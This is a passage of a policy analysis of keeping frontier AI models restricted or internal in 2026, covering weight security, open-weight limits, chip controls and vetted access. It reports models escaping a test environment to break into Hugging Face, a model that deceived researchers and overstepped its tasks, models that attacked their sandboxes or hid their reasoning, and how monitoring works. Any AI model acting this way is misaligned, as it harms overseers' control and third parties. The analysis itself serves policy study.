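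Foreign customers' trust may be harder to recover. The Stimson Center argued in June that countries that had seen Washington withhold a model at will might choose Chinese AI instead. RUSI expects more of them to build on open-weight models, accept that these are some months behind, and invest in their own skills and data. Its examples include Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Latam-GPT in Latin America. But Latam-GPT reflects an older wish for independence, since Chile's president announced it in February, four months before the directive.

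Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the directive, but must have trained it beforehand. The release date doesn't show whether users who had lost Fable 5 moved to GLM-5.2.

Usage figures offer only slight support. Axios reported in late June that the use of Chinese open models had surged in recent weeks on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many different models, and that Chinese models held several of its top places. Axios linked the increase to customers trying to spend less, not to the government's orders. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably respond to prices faster than a bank or a ministry would. OpenRouter's figures also exclude anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private server. Customers who lost Fable 5 had American substitutes, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models.

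A better test would compare the use of Chinese models across countries. Americans and foreigners lost access to Fable 5 on the same day, but only foreigners had to fear another rule about nationality. If use had grown faster in Europe or Asia than in the United States, at similar prices, that would be good evidence that the directive drove people away. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

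In the best-documented switch of that summer, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because of the safeguards on American models, not because the government had cut off access to them. Ministries and large companies change suppliers slowly, often under contracts that run for years, so few of them could have switched during a 19-day suspension even if it convinced them that they should.

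## Models kept inside the company

In most of these cases, at least some outsiders could use the restricted model. The strictest restriction limits access to the developer's own staff, or to staff and a few partners. Every new model goes through this stage while its developer trains and tests it. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Google each deliberately kept a model at this stage for longer, and some employees at the leading companies asked whether their strongest models should ever be made available more widely.

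### Astra, August to November 2026

On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than the level below.

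OpenAI delayed Astra's release and also paused all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, so its own researchers lost some use of it too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model because of its hacking ability.

Some training had already stopped for two weeks after an accident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It did not restart its largest training run until 28 August.

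OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test on which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. OpenAI then tried Astra on 20 more recent flaws in the same part of the Chrome browser, and it found and used two further, previously unknown flaws. The company still judged its safeguards strong enough for a release.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Approved organisations got it first, and paying customers were due to get it within days (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

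On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). This time OpenAI was concerned about what the model itself might do, even with an honest user.

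OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November. Paying subscribers and outside programmers could use it the same day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Withholding one version therefore did not delay the series for long.

### Gemini 4 Argon, September and October 2026

On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but withheld it from the public (Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. Google planned to widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust, but did not give a date (Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)).

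Under its *Fairwind Program* for security partners, Google DeepMind checks the background of organisations that apply, limits use to their internal security teams, and forbids them to share or sell access.

The restriction lasted 13 days, which gave defenders very little time. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the model was available to everyone. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Google was trying to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Google may simply have finished its tests, but a company behind its competitors has a strong reason to finish them quickly.

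### The debate in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

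A news article reported that staff at AI companies were debating whether to reserve future leading models for internal use, and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones. One proposal was to keep the models internal and sell products built with them. The sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist, so the article is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many employees take each side.

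OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Mills did not report that either company had decided to stop releasing its best models.

| Model | Start of the announced restriction | What happened next | Status |
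|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Release began on 3 September, after 27 days | Public, but with limits on advanced hacking |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later | Cancelled |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Google released it on 13 October, after 13 days | Public |
| Stronger models at Anthropic and OpenAI | No announcement | Staff debated internal-only use in November | Unreleased, with no decision reported |

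### What a model can do before its release

Anthropic also told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Developers let their models write and run code, so a model can affect the outside world even if no customer uses it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a closed test environment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) also mentions recent breaches by Anthropic and Meta models.

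OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Developers sometimes switch off such safeguards to measure everything a model can do, so a model can be more dangerous during testing than after its release.

OpenAI responded partly by monitoring its own models more closely. Before August, it did not monitor every internal run in which a model used tools. Its new system examines the model's internal activity at each token and passes suspicious cases to other AI systems, which review the model's reasoning and actions. Monitored work takes roughly 20% more computing.

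OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could do a lot of damage in an hour, so automatic controls matter too. By September OpenAI had added monitoring to Astra that could stop suspicious activity by itself.

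The company also tested whether its models would attack the systems around them instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is an improvement, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. According to Fried, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in some tests. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, but less than a month later it cancelled the next version for deception and disobedience.

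Faults in an internal model may also outlast it. Delaney and Acharya (2025) warn in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a model with access to a company's code and training systems could pass subtle faults to the models it helps build. An attacker could plant such a fault, perhaps by adding harmful examples to the training data.

### Theft of an unreleased model

Internal models are especially attractive to thieves. Delaney and Acharya point out that a rival country that steals a model only after its release is still months behind, while stealing an internal model could bring it level with the leaders.

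Two incidents show that companies' internal systems can be breached or exposed. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers designed their models. In July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Neither incident involved stolen model weights.

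Keeping a model inside the company may reduce the risk of theft a little. A company that serves millions of customers has to copy the weights to many machines, often in several data centres, while its own researchers may need far fewer copies. But the weights remain on computers connected to a large organisation, and protecting them still depends on the company's security.

### What outsiders cannot check

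Customers and outside testers often notice problems that a developer missed. For example, Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5 within days of its release. If a model stays inside the company, nobody outside can test its abilities or confirm that the company is monitoring it as carefully as it says.

The public may not know that such a model exists, or may learn about it only from its results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof showed that the model was extremely good at mathematics, but outsiders could not learn from it how well the company could control the model.

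Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that policymakers also could not track the abilities of internal models or verify their security. The United States has since created a voluntary review, but it takes place before a developer offers a model to outside partners. A company that never intends to offer its model to anyone outside may see no reason to request a review.

A company can keep a model non-public without keeping it secret, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. It announced that Astra might be rated Critical one day after reaching that conclusion, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. This gave defenders some warning, but OpenAI chose what to disclose and when.

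### How outside researchers fall behind

Many AI safety researchers work at universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes. Some need to study the strongest models, which can require retraining a model or looking at its internal activity. Others want to use the models to speed up their work, such as developing better ways to control AI. Five obstacles can put these researchers at a disadvantage to a company's own employees. The most serious is when the company doesn't release a model, because no amount of money or skill will then get an outsider access to it.

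Outsiders can't easily prepare to qualify for access, because the conditions keep changing. Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners for the importance of their software, so a small safety institute would have gained little by improving its security. Two months later, a US government directive made nationality the deciding condition.

A delay before release has a similar but temporary effect, which matters more when models improve faster. Suppose the best model's usefulness for research doubles every six months. An outsider's three-month-old model is then about 70% as useful as the one employees have. If usefulness doubles every six weeks instead, the same delay makes the outsider's model 25% as useful.

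Safeguards can also make a public model less useful than the internal version. In the summer of 2026, Fable 5's filters stopped some outside researchers from working on unusual designs for small, harmless models, although others did similar work without trouble. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a version without the usual safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also expects companies that sign it to give evaluators suitable access to such versions. But neither arrangement necessarily lets researchers use these versions for their own projects.

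Cost is another obstacle. A researcher who pays the public price or reaches a request limit can do less with a model than an employee who can use the company's computers. Donors might cover the difference if companies sold access at cost, but they can't buy computing that a company prefers to use itself.

Employees can also train the model further for their own tasks, which outsiders often can't do. For outsiders who only want to use the model, this limit is probably the smallest of the five obstacles, since a model adapted for a company's research should also be good at similar work elsewhere. It matters much more to people who study how models behave and change.

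A company could remove much of the disadvantage by admitting a few outside groups. If 1,000 employees can use a model, adding 50 vetted researchers raises the number of people who might misuse it by 5%. For most purposes the researchers would need only hosted access, so they would not have the weights to leak. The company might still worry about its trade secrets or about weaker security at small organisations.

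Safety researchers inside the companies keep their access and do some of the most important work. But they depend on their employer for their jobs and for permission to publish. An outside group can more easily say that a model is unsafe when the company would prefer to continue.

### A research lead that grows by itself

Companies have a commercial reason to keep a model private if it is good at AI research. Delaney and Acharya point out that selling access gives competitors the same tool. They mention that Google's engineers already had a coding assistant, trained on company data, that outsiders could not use.

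Suppose two companies are level, and one has an internal model that makes its research 30% faster. After a year, it has made 15.6 months of progress at the old pace while its competitor has made 12, a lead of 3.6 months. It can use that lead to build a better research model, which may increase its advantage. This calculation is only illustrative, because extra ideas help less if the company lacks the computing power to test them. If both companies have equally good internal models, neither gains on the other, but both may pull ahead of other companies.

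Keeping a model internal also prevents competitors from distilling it. In the earlier rough calculation, distillation shortened a follower's lag by about two to six months. Keeping the model internal would remove only part of that gain, because followers could still learn from the leader's weaker public models.

### Concentration of power

If only a few hundred or a few thousand people can use the most capable AI, the companies that employ them gain power that customers and voters do not share. Those companies can decide which scientific problems the model is used for and which companies or governments benefit from it. A model that is far better at hacking than others could give its owner access to other people's secrets. If it also speeds up AI research, the owner may stay ahead without needing anyone's cooperation. The public would have to trust a handful of executives, even if they all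 meant well.

Supporters of restriction reply that a few accountable companies are easier to oversee than millions of private copies. Inspectors could visit their data centres, examine records of use and question the people responsible. A government can also stop a model that runs only on a company's servers, as the United States did within one evening with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but nobody can do this to GLM-5.3. If a model could help one person cause a disaster, giving everyone equal access would also give it to dangerous people.

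This reply is strong if someone holds the companies to account. Delaney and Acharya compare AI developers to laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which must follow safety rules even if they sell nothing. The United States does not yet have comparable oversight of internal AI models. Its review is voluntary and follows a secret procedure. Having only a few companies to inspect makes oversight cheaper, but officials still need the right to enter, enough expertise to understand what they find, and the power to order changes.

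Government oversight can also concentrate power further. An official who controls access to the best models could favour friendly companies, or demand to use a model privately for surveillance. Courts, legislatures and independent testers would therefore need to oversee the government.

A company can keep a model internal, host it for public use, or release its weights. Public hosting spreads the practical advantages of AI more widely than internal-only use does, without the permanent loss of control that comes with open weights. It doesn't make the company democratic, however, and the company can still reserve a stronger version for itself.

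### Is internal-only use more stable than gated release?

A model used only inside the company is harder for outsiders to access or copy. There are no partner accounts for them to use, as the Discord group did with Mythos Preview, and no customer requests among which they could hide a distillation campaign. Fewer people also know how to reach the model.

In the earlier illustration, a gated release lasted 6.7 months on average. Internal-only use removes the monthly rate of 0.02 for misuse of approved access, which raises the average to 7.7 months if employees are no more likely than before to take a copy. If preventing distillation also halves the monthly rate at which a rival produces an equivalent model, from 0.12 to 0.06, the average becomes 14.3 months.

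But the company can also end the restriction itself by releasing the model. If it did so after two months on average, that would add 0.5 per month to the rate at which restrictions end. The restriction would then last only 1.8 months on average, and in almost nine cases out of ten it would end because the company released the model. Astra and Argon are consistent with this, since OpenAI and Google released them within weeks without any known leak of the weights or an equivalent open model.

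The most obvious pressure to release a model is financial, because training a leading model is very expensive and customers pay for better ones. A company could bring in money for a while without releasing its best model by making its older models cheaper, selling products built with the internal model, or showing that model privately to investors. A government could also pay for it. Still, some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

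Competition limits how long a company can go without improving its public models. Open-weight models are only about four months behind on average, so the company's customers might be able to download something equally good by the following spring or summer. Open developers would progress more slowly without stronger public models to distil, but they could continue their own research. An agreement among all the leading companies would reduce the pressure they put on one another, but not the pressure from developers outside the agreement.

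Employees can push a company toward releasing a model or against it. Researchers who want the public to use their work may leave a company that keeps everything internal and join a competitor. Even if they take no files, their knowledge of the company's methods can help the competitor build an equivalent model. Other employees may leave because they think a release is reckless. In November, the staff whose views Mills reported were mostly worried about releasing too much.

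When a company gives in to these pressures, it usually offers hosted access with safeguards, which is much easier to reverse than the LLaMA leak or the publication of GLM-5.3. Keeping a model internal therefore protects it from outsiders better than gated release does, but is probably harder to sustain commercially.

Companies may keep models internal for longer than the known cases suggest, because outsiders can't tell how long a company has held a model it never announced. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but did not plan to release it for months. Outsiders knew about the model because OpenAI had publicised the result.

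## Proposals to make restriction last longer, or to rely on it less

Restriction can end because someone steals the model, because people with approved access leak it, or because a rival publishes an equivalent. Most proposals for making restriction last address only one of these routes. Other proposals are meant to reduce the harm once restriction ends.

### Security against theft

The usual standard for judging the security of model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which interviewed 32 experts on security and AI. The report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should usually stop.

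| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, and two independent layers of defence |
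| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, and eight layers of defence |

Limiting how fast data can leave the servers would slow the theft of a model's weights, because the files are large. A thief with a fast connection could copy GLM-5.3's weights in under two hours. If hardware capped outgoing data at one megabyte a second, the theft would take almost nine days, and staff might notice it. But the servers also have to send out the model's answers, which matters if the model is popular. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and whether they would badly hinder legitimate use.

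They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. From SL4 upwards, security measures take up much more staff time and are much less convenient. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an assessment written after the launch of Mythos Preview, puts the leading companies at about SL3, which is not enough to stop a capable state. Anthropic has adopted some stricter measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. In May 2025 it described its security as protection against attackers other than states. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for improvement, but in February 2026 it called such goals "not hard commitments".

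Work on the highest security level, SL5, has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government rules for rooms that hold secret material and for equipment that gives off revealing signals. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to secure hardware, software, staff and buildings. Few people oppose better security in principle, and the main obstacle is cost. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that ignoring the burden on employees will lead to inaction, and suggests starting with the most dangerous internal models.

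Better hardware might also make it safer to give models to customers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes chips or devices that physically protect the weights, so companies could use models in very sensitive places. A device that let customers run a model but not copy it would prevent the kind of leak Mistral had.

Protecting the weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge and points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Security also doesn't stop a rival from training its own model. In the earlier illustration, preventing all theft made the restriction last only about two weeks longer.

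Better security could intensify a race between companies or countries. If a rival can steal the winner's model after two months, the winner's advantage lasts only two months. Keeping the model safe for a year would make that advantage last six times as long and make coming second worse, so both sides would have more reason to hurry. *AI Security Priorities* argues the opposite, that theft would intensify a race by wiping out what may be years of advantage. A leader that expects thieves to erase its lead also has little reason to use that lead to work on safety.

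Which effect is larger depends on how long the lead would last without theft. As long as rivals catch up within months on their own, even perfect security adds little to the value of winning. The concern would be more serious if one country got so far ahead that theft was its rival's only way to catch up.

### Limits on open weights

One proposal is to limit what developers may publish, since publication ended most of the restriction on Mythos Preview's abilities. The idea became publicly disputed in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models.

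Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights give more people access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of weights they publish, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

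By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI were among those that joined later. OpenAI's signature is surprising because only days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that it and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a company's position tends to match how it makes money. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else has. The letter is therefore better evidence of commercial interests than of how dangerous open weights are.

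Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals. He instead proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

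Scott Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic had not said what should happen then. Amodei wants the tests to determine whether open models pose more risk. But a mandatory test restricts models only if they can fail it. If a model fails because it has strong hacking abilities and removable safeguards, the test effectively bans the most capable open models.

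Toh and Jain want regulators to sort models into three tiers by ability, independence, area of use and demonstrated safety. A model's highest score on any of these would decide its tier. Nobody could download the weights of a top-tier model. Students and most researchers would still have open models of lower ability, but they would lose access to the best ones.

The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, which limits what any American or European rule can do. A US law could stop American companies from hosting GLM-5.3, but it couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing the next version or an attacker from downloading it abroad. In July the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Sanctions might slow those developers, but they would not make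 it illegal in China to publish weights. China's own AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Alexander doubts that open weights can last in the long run, but would wait for the first serious harm before restricting them. He thinks campaigners should demand action in advance only where the first disaster would come too late to learn from, as with an AI that hides its intentions until it can take control. He doesn't think hacking meets this test. It might cause billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

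This is a reasonable reading of politics, but it overlooks the main problem with open weights, which is that a ban passed after a disaster would apply to the next model while attackers kept the one that caused it. Waiting is safe only if society can cope with the models already published by then. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees two realistic outcomes once open models match Mythos. Either people fix enough flaws in time, or they live with the damage. He expected such models within a year, and GLM-5.3 appeared about a month later.

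### Delay, training data and treaties

A developer can also wait before publishing weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks. This requires no new law, and the developer can sell hosted access in the meantime. If Z.ai had waited 90 days, the usual time for fixing a reported flaw, GLM-5.3's weights would have appeared on 12 November, 219 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview instead of 143, giving defenders about 50% more time. But Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2, so the weights might already have been out of date after 90 days. A developer that attracts users by publishing its best model therefore has good reason to refuse to wait that long.

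Developers could also publish models that never learned the dangerous material. If a developer removes texts about dangerous viruses before training, an attacker who undoes the model's trained refusals still has to find the material and teach it to the model. This prevents some kinds of misuse without keeping the model private. However, the developer has to do the filtering, and honest users lose some legitimate knowledge. An attacker may also be able to put the missing documents into the prompt.

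Removing dangerous material from training data is poorly suited to limiting hacking ability. A model that writes and debugs software well already has most of the skills it needs to find flaws, and Z.ai called GLM-5.3's hacking ability "emergent". Removing the material that teaches those skills would also remove much of what makes the model a good programmer. Amodei also mentions modular training, which aims to keep different abilities in separable parts of a model, as promising research for open weights.

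An agreement between states could cover developers in every country that joined. Amodei writes that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Willison writes that on 28 July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was about the speed of progress rather than the publication of weights, but an agreement on either would need a way to check that others comply.

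Mowshowitz compares the problem to a stag hunt, a game in which players do best if they all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone does badly. Suppose two countries each gain 4 points if both withhold dangerous weights and 2 if both publish. If only one publishes, it gains 3 and the other gains nothing. A country then does better by withholding only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to withhold too. Inspections could provide that confidence, but they would expose valuable secrets to foreigners. An agreement on publication would also do nothing about Amodei's greatest fear, a powerful model that an authoritarian government trains in secret for its own army and police.

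### Limits on chips

Copies of a model need chips to run, so governments could try to control the hardware instead of the file. Amodei supports stopping sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and acting against smuggling. He argues that China can't build models stronger than America's without American chips. These restrictions would slow rivals that might publish an equivalent model, but would also give them more reason to distil, since distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch. American chip makers would also lose sales.

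Chip limits do much less once weights are public. GLM-5.3 runs on eight modern chips, and someone who buys or rents eight is hard to pick out among the many people who use such hardware for ordinary work. The model's design also reduces the calculation needed to run it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion weights, about 5%, for each token, though the hardware must still have enough memory for all of them.

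Chip limits can still restrict the scale of misuse. If a server with eight chips can run 50 AI agents at once, an attacker with a hundred servers can run 5,000, which matters greatly when the aim is to search thousands of networks for a weakness. Governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips and to cut off those who attack others. Legitimate customers would lose some privacy, and the rule would not cover privately owned machines or data centres in countries that had not adopted it.

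### Approved users beside a public model

OpenAI and Anthropic now combine a public model with strict safeguards and more permissive access for people they have vetted. OpenAI announced two levels of such access on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the external filters that block hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and other general models. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained further on security work and that refuses far fewer requests.

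OpenAI measured how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. The public model did so 1.5% of the time, the same model under Daybreak Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference to the most sensitive requests because the model was still trained to refuse them. However, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. For some defenders, then, the main benefit of approval is a model that will carry out their requests, rather than a more skilled one.

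To get access, users must prove their identity, accept limits on what they may do, sign legal statements and let OpenAI monitor their work. Since 1 September individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. The key makes a shared or stolen password harder to use, though an approved person can still run requests for somebody else.

Anthropic asks applicants to its Cyber Verification Program to describe their organisation and their security work, and to confirm that they have the security controls required for the level of access they want. Individuals and customers on several subscription plans can get only the lowest level, which Anthropic calls Defense. An experienced independent researcher may therefore have less access than a junior employee at a large company. In April the application form, *Cyber Use Case*, also excluded organisations whose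 contracts prevented Anthropic from keeping their data, which may be the ones with the most sensitive secrets.

Even accurate vetting turns away many honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them attackers and the rest defenders. If the checks stop nine of the attackers but wrongly reject 5% of the defenders, one attacker gets in and about 500 defenders are refused. Looser checks would admit more of those defenders, but also more attackers. A small hospital may never apply, because it has nobody who could use the model.

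The safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, advises companies to get approval and practise with the tools before they need them. This is sensible, but organisations with few security staff are the least likely to do it.

Access tiers for approved users let developers help defenders without releasing the weights or giving up the power to ban users. These tiers do not stop a rival from publishing an equivalent model, and they let companies decide who counts as a defender. The Stimson Center objects to giving private companies this much power, and Toh and Jain would have regulators decide instead.

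### Preparing for restriction to end

The Stimson Center argued on 29 June that restriction works only in the short term, because other developers will soon match any restricted model. It expected an open equivalent of Mythos within a year, and GLM-5.3 came close in two months. It wants governments to spend more on making systems able to withstand attacks or recover from them. Its suggestions include faster patching and software that detects intruders by their behaviour, which can catch them even when they exploit a flaw nobody knew about. It contrasts this with the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from CISA's budget.

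Resilience reduces the damage if a model gets out, however that happens, but does nothing to keep models restricted. It also helps against human hackers. The burden falls on everyone who runs a computer system, including many who gain nothing from AI.

Restriction and resilience can work together if developers and governments plan for the restriction to end. The UK's AI Security Institute treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, and recently measured that lag at four to seven months for hacking. A developer could announce at the start roughly when it expects open models to catch up, give access to the defenders who need longest to prepare, and widen access as its safeguards improve. With Project Glasswing, Anthropic aimed to give defenders "a window of time", but most of them joined late or not at all.

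On 17 August, eleven days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Brockman warned in *The Defender's Window* that the model seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but he did not call for a ban. He urged companies to give their security teams AI agents immediately, start with systems connected to the internet, and have the agents write and test fixes as well as find flaws. As an example, he asked OpenAI's public model to check his simple website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. OpenAI sells these tools and so benefits from the advice, but Brockman notes that competitors' tools would also work.

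But a personal website is a very easy case because its owner can change everything in an afternoon. A hospital may need a manufacturer's approval to update a scanner, and can't switch it off while patients are waiting. The Next Web reported that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, said a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is more optimistic because a defence that stops one attack can be used against millions of others. That is true of software that updates itself, but less so of old equipment that somebody has to fix by hand.

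Attackers have also become faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A hospital that takes 30 days to install a patch would usually have finished months before an exploit existed in 2022, but now it could be exposed for all but the first 10 hours of those 30 days. A better tool for finding flaws would hardly help the hospital, which needs replacement equipment, staff who can install updates, separate networks that keep an intruder from spreading, and a way to treat patients when the computers are down. Most of this takes longer than four to seven months, so the work has to start before anyone announces the next dangerous model.

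### Why biology is different

Temporary restriction suits hacking risks because defenders can use the restricted model to fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. Nobody can patch the human immune system like this. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He compares that defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines.

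In the earlier calculation, defenders who needed three months had a 69% chance of finishing before the restriction failed. The chance falls to 22% if they need two years. A few months of early access to a model would give scientists time to begin work on detection and vaccines, but probably not to finish it.

Alexander is less worried because most people who have attempted biological attacks were bad at it, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. Common agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread from person to person. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably alarm governments in time.

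As Alexander acknowledges, attacks may be too rare to give this warning. Suppose somebody attempts one every five years on average, and models take one year to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of at least one attempt during that year is about 18%. If AI also made attempts ten times as common, the chance would rise to 86%. Alexander expects attempts to become more frequent, but a policy that depends on this would work only if a small attack came first and investigators recognised AI's part in it before a large one.

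Defenders do have one advantage in biology. An attacker who gets instructions from a model still has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and avoid infection, while a hacker can do everything from a computer. The defences that Toner lists, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment, work whichever model an attacker uses. Defenders also don't need a restricted model to put them in place, so they don't have to wait for access.

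The case for keeping weights private is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking, even though a few months' delay achieves less. Removing dangerous training data may also work better in biology, because a model can be a good programmer without knowing how to make a virus more contagious. But in Anthropic's distillation experiments, models gained dangerous biological abilities from exchanges that contained little biology, which suggests that general reasoning can make up for some of the missing material. Stricter rules would also hold back vaccine researchers, as Fable 5's filters did when they blocked most harmless biology questions.
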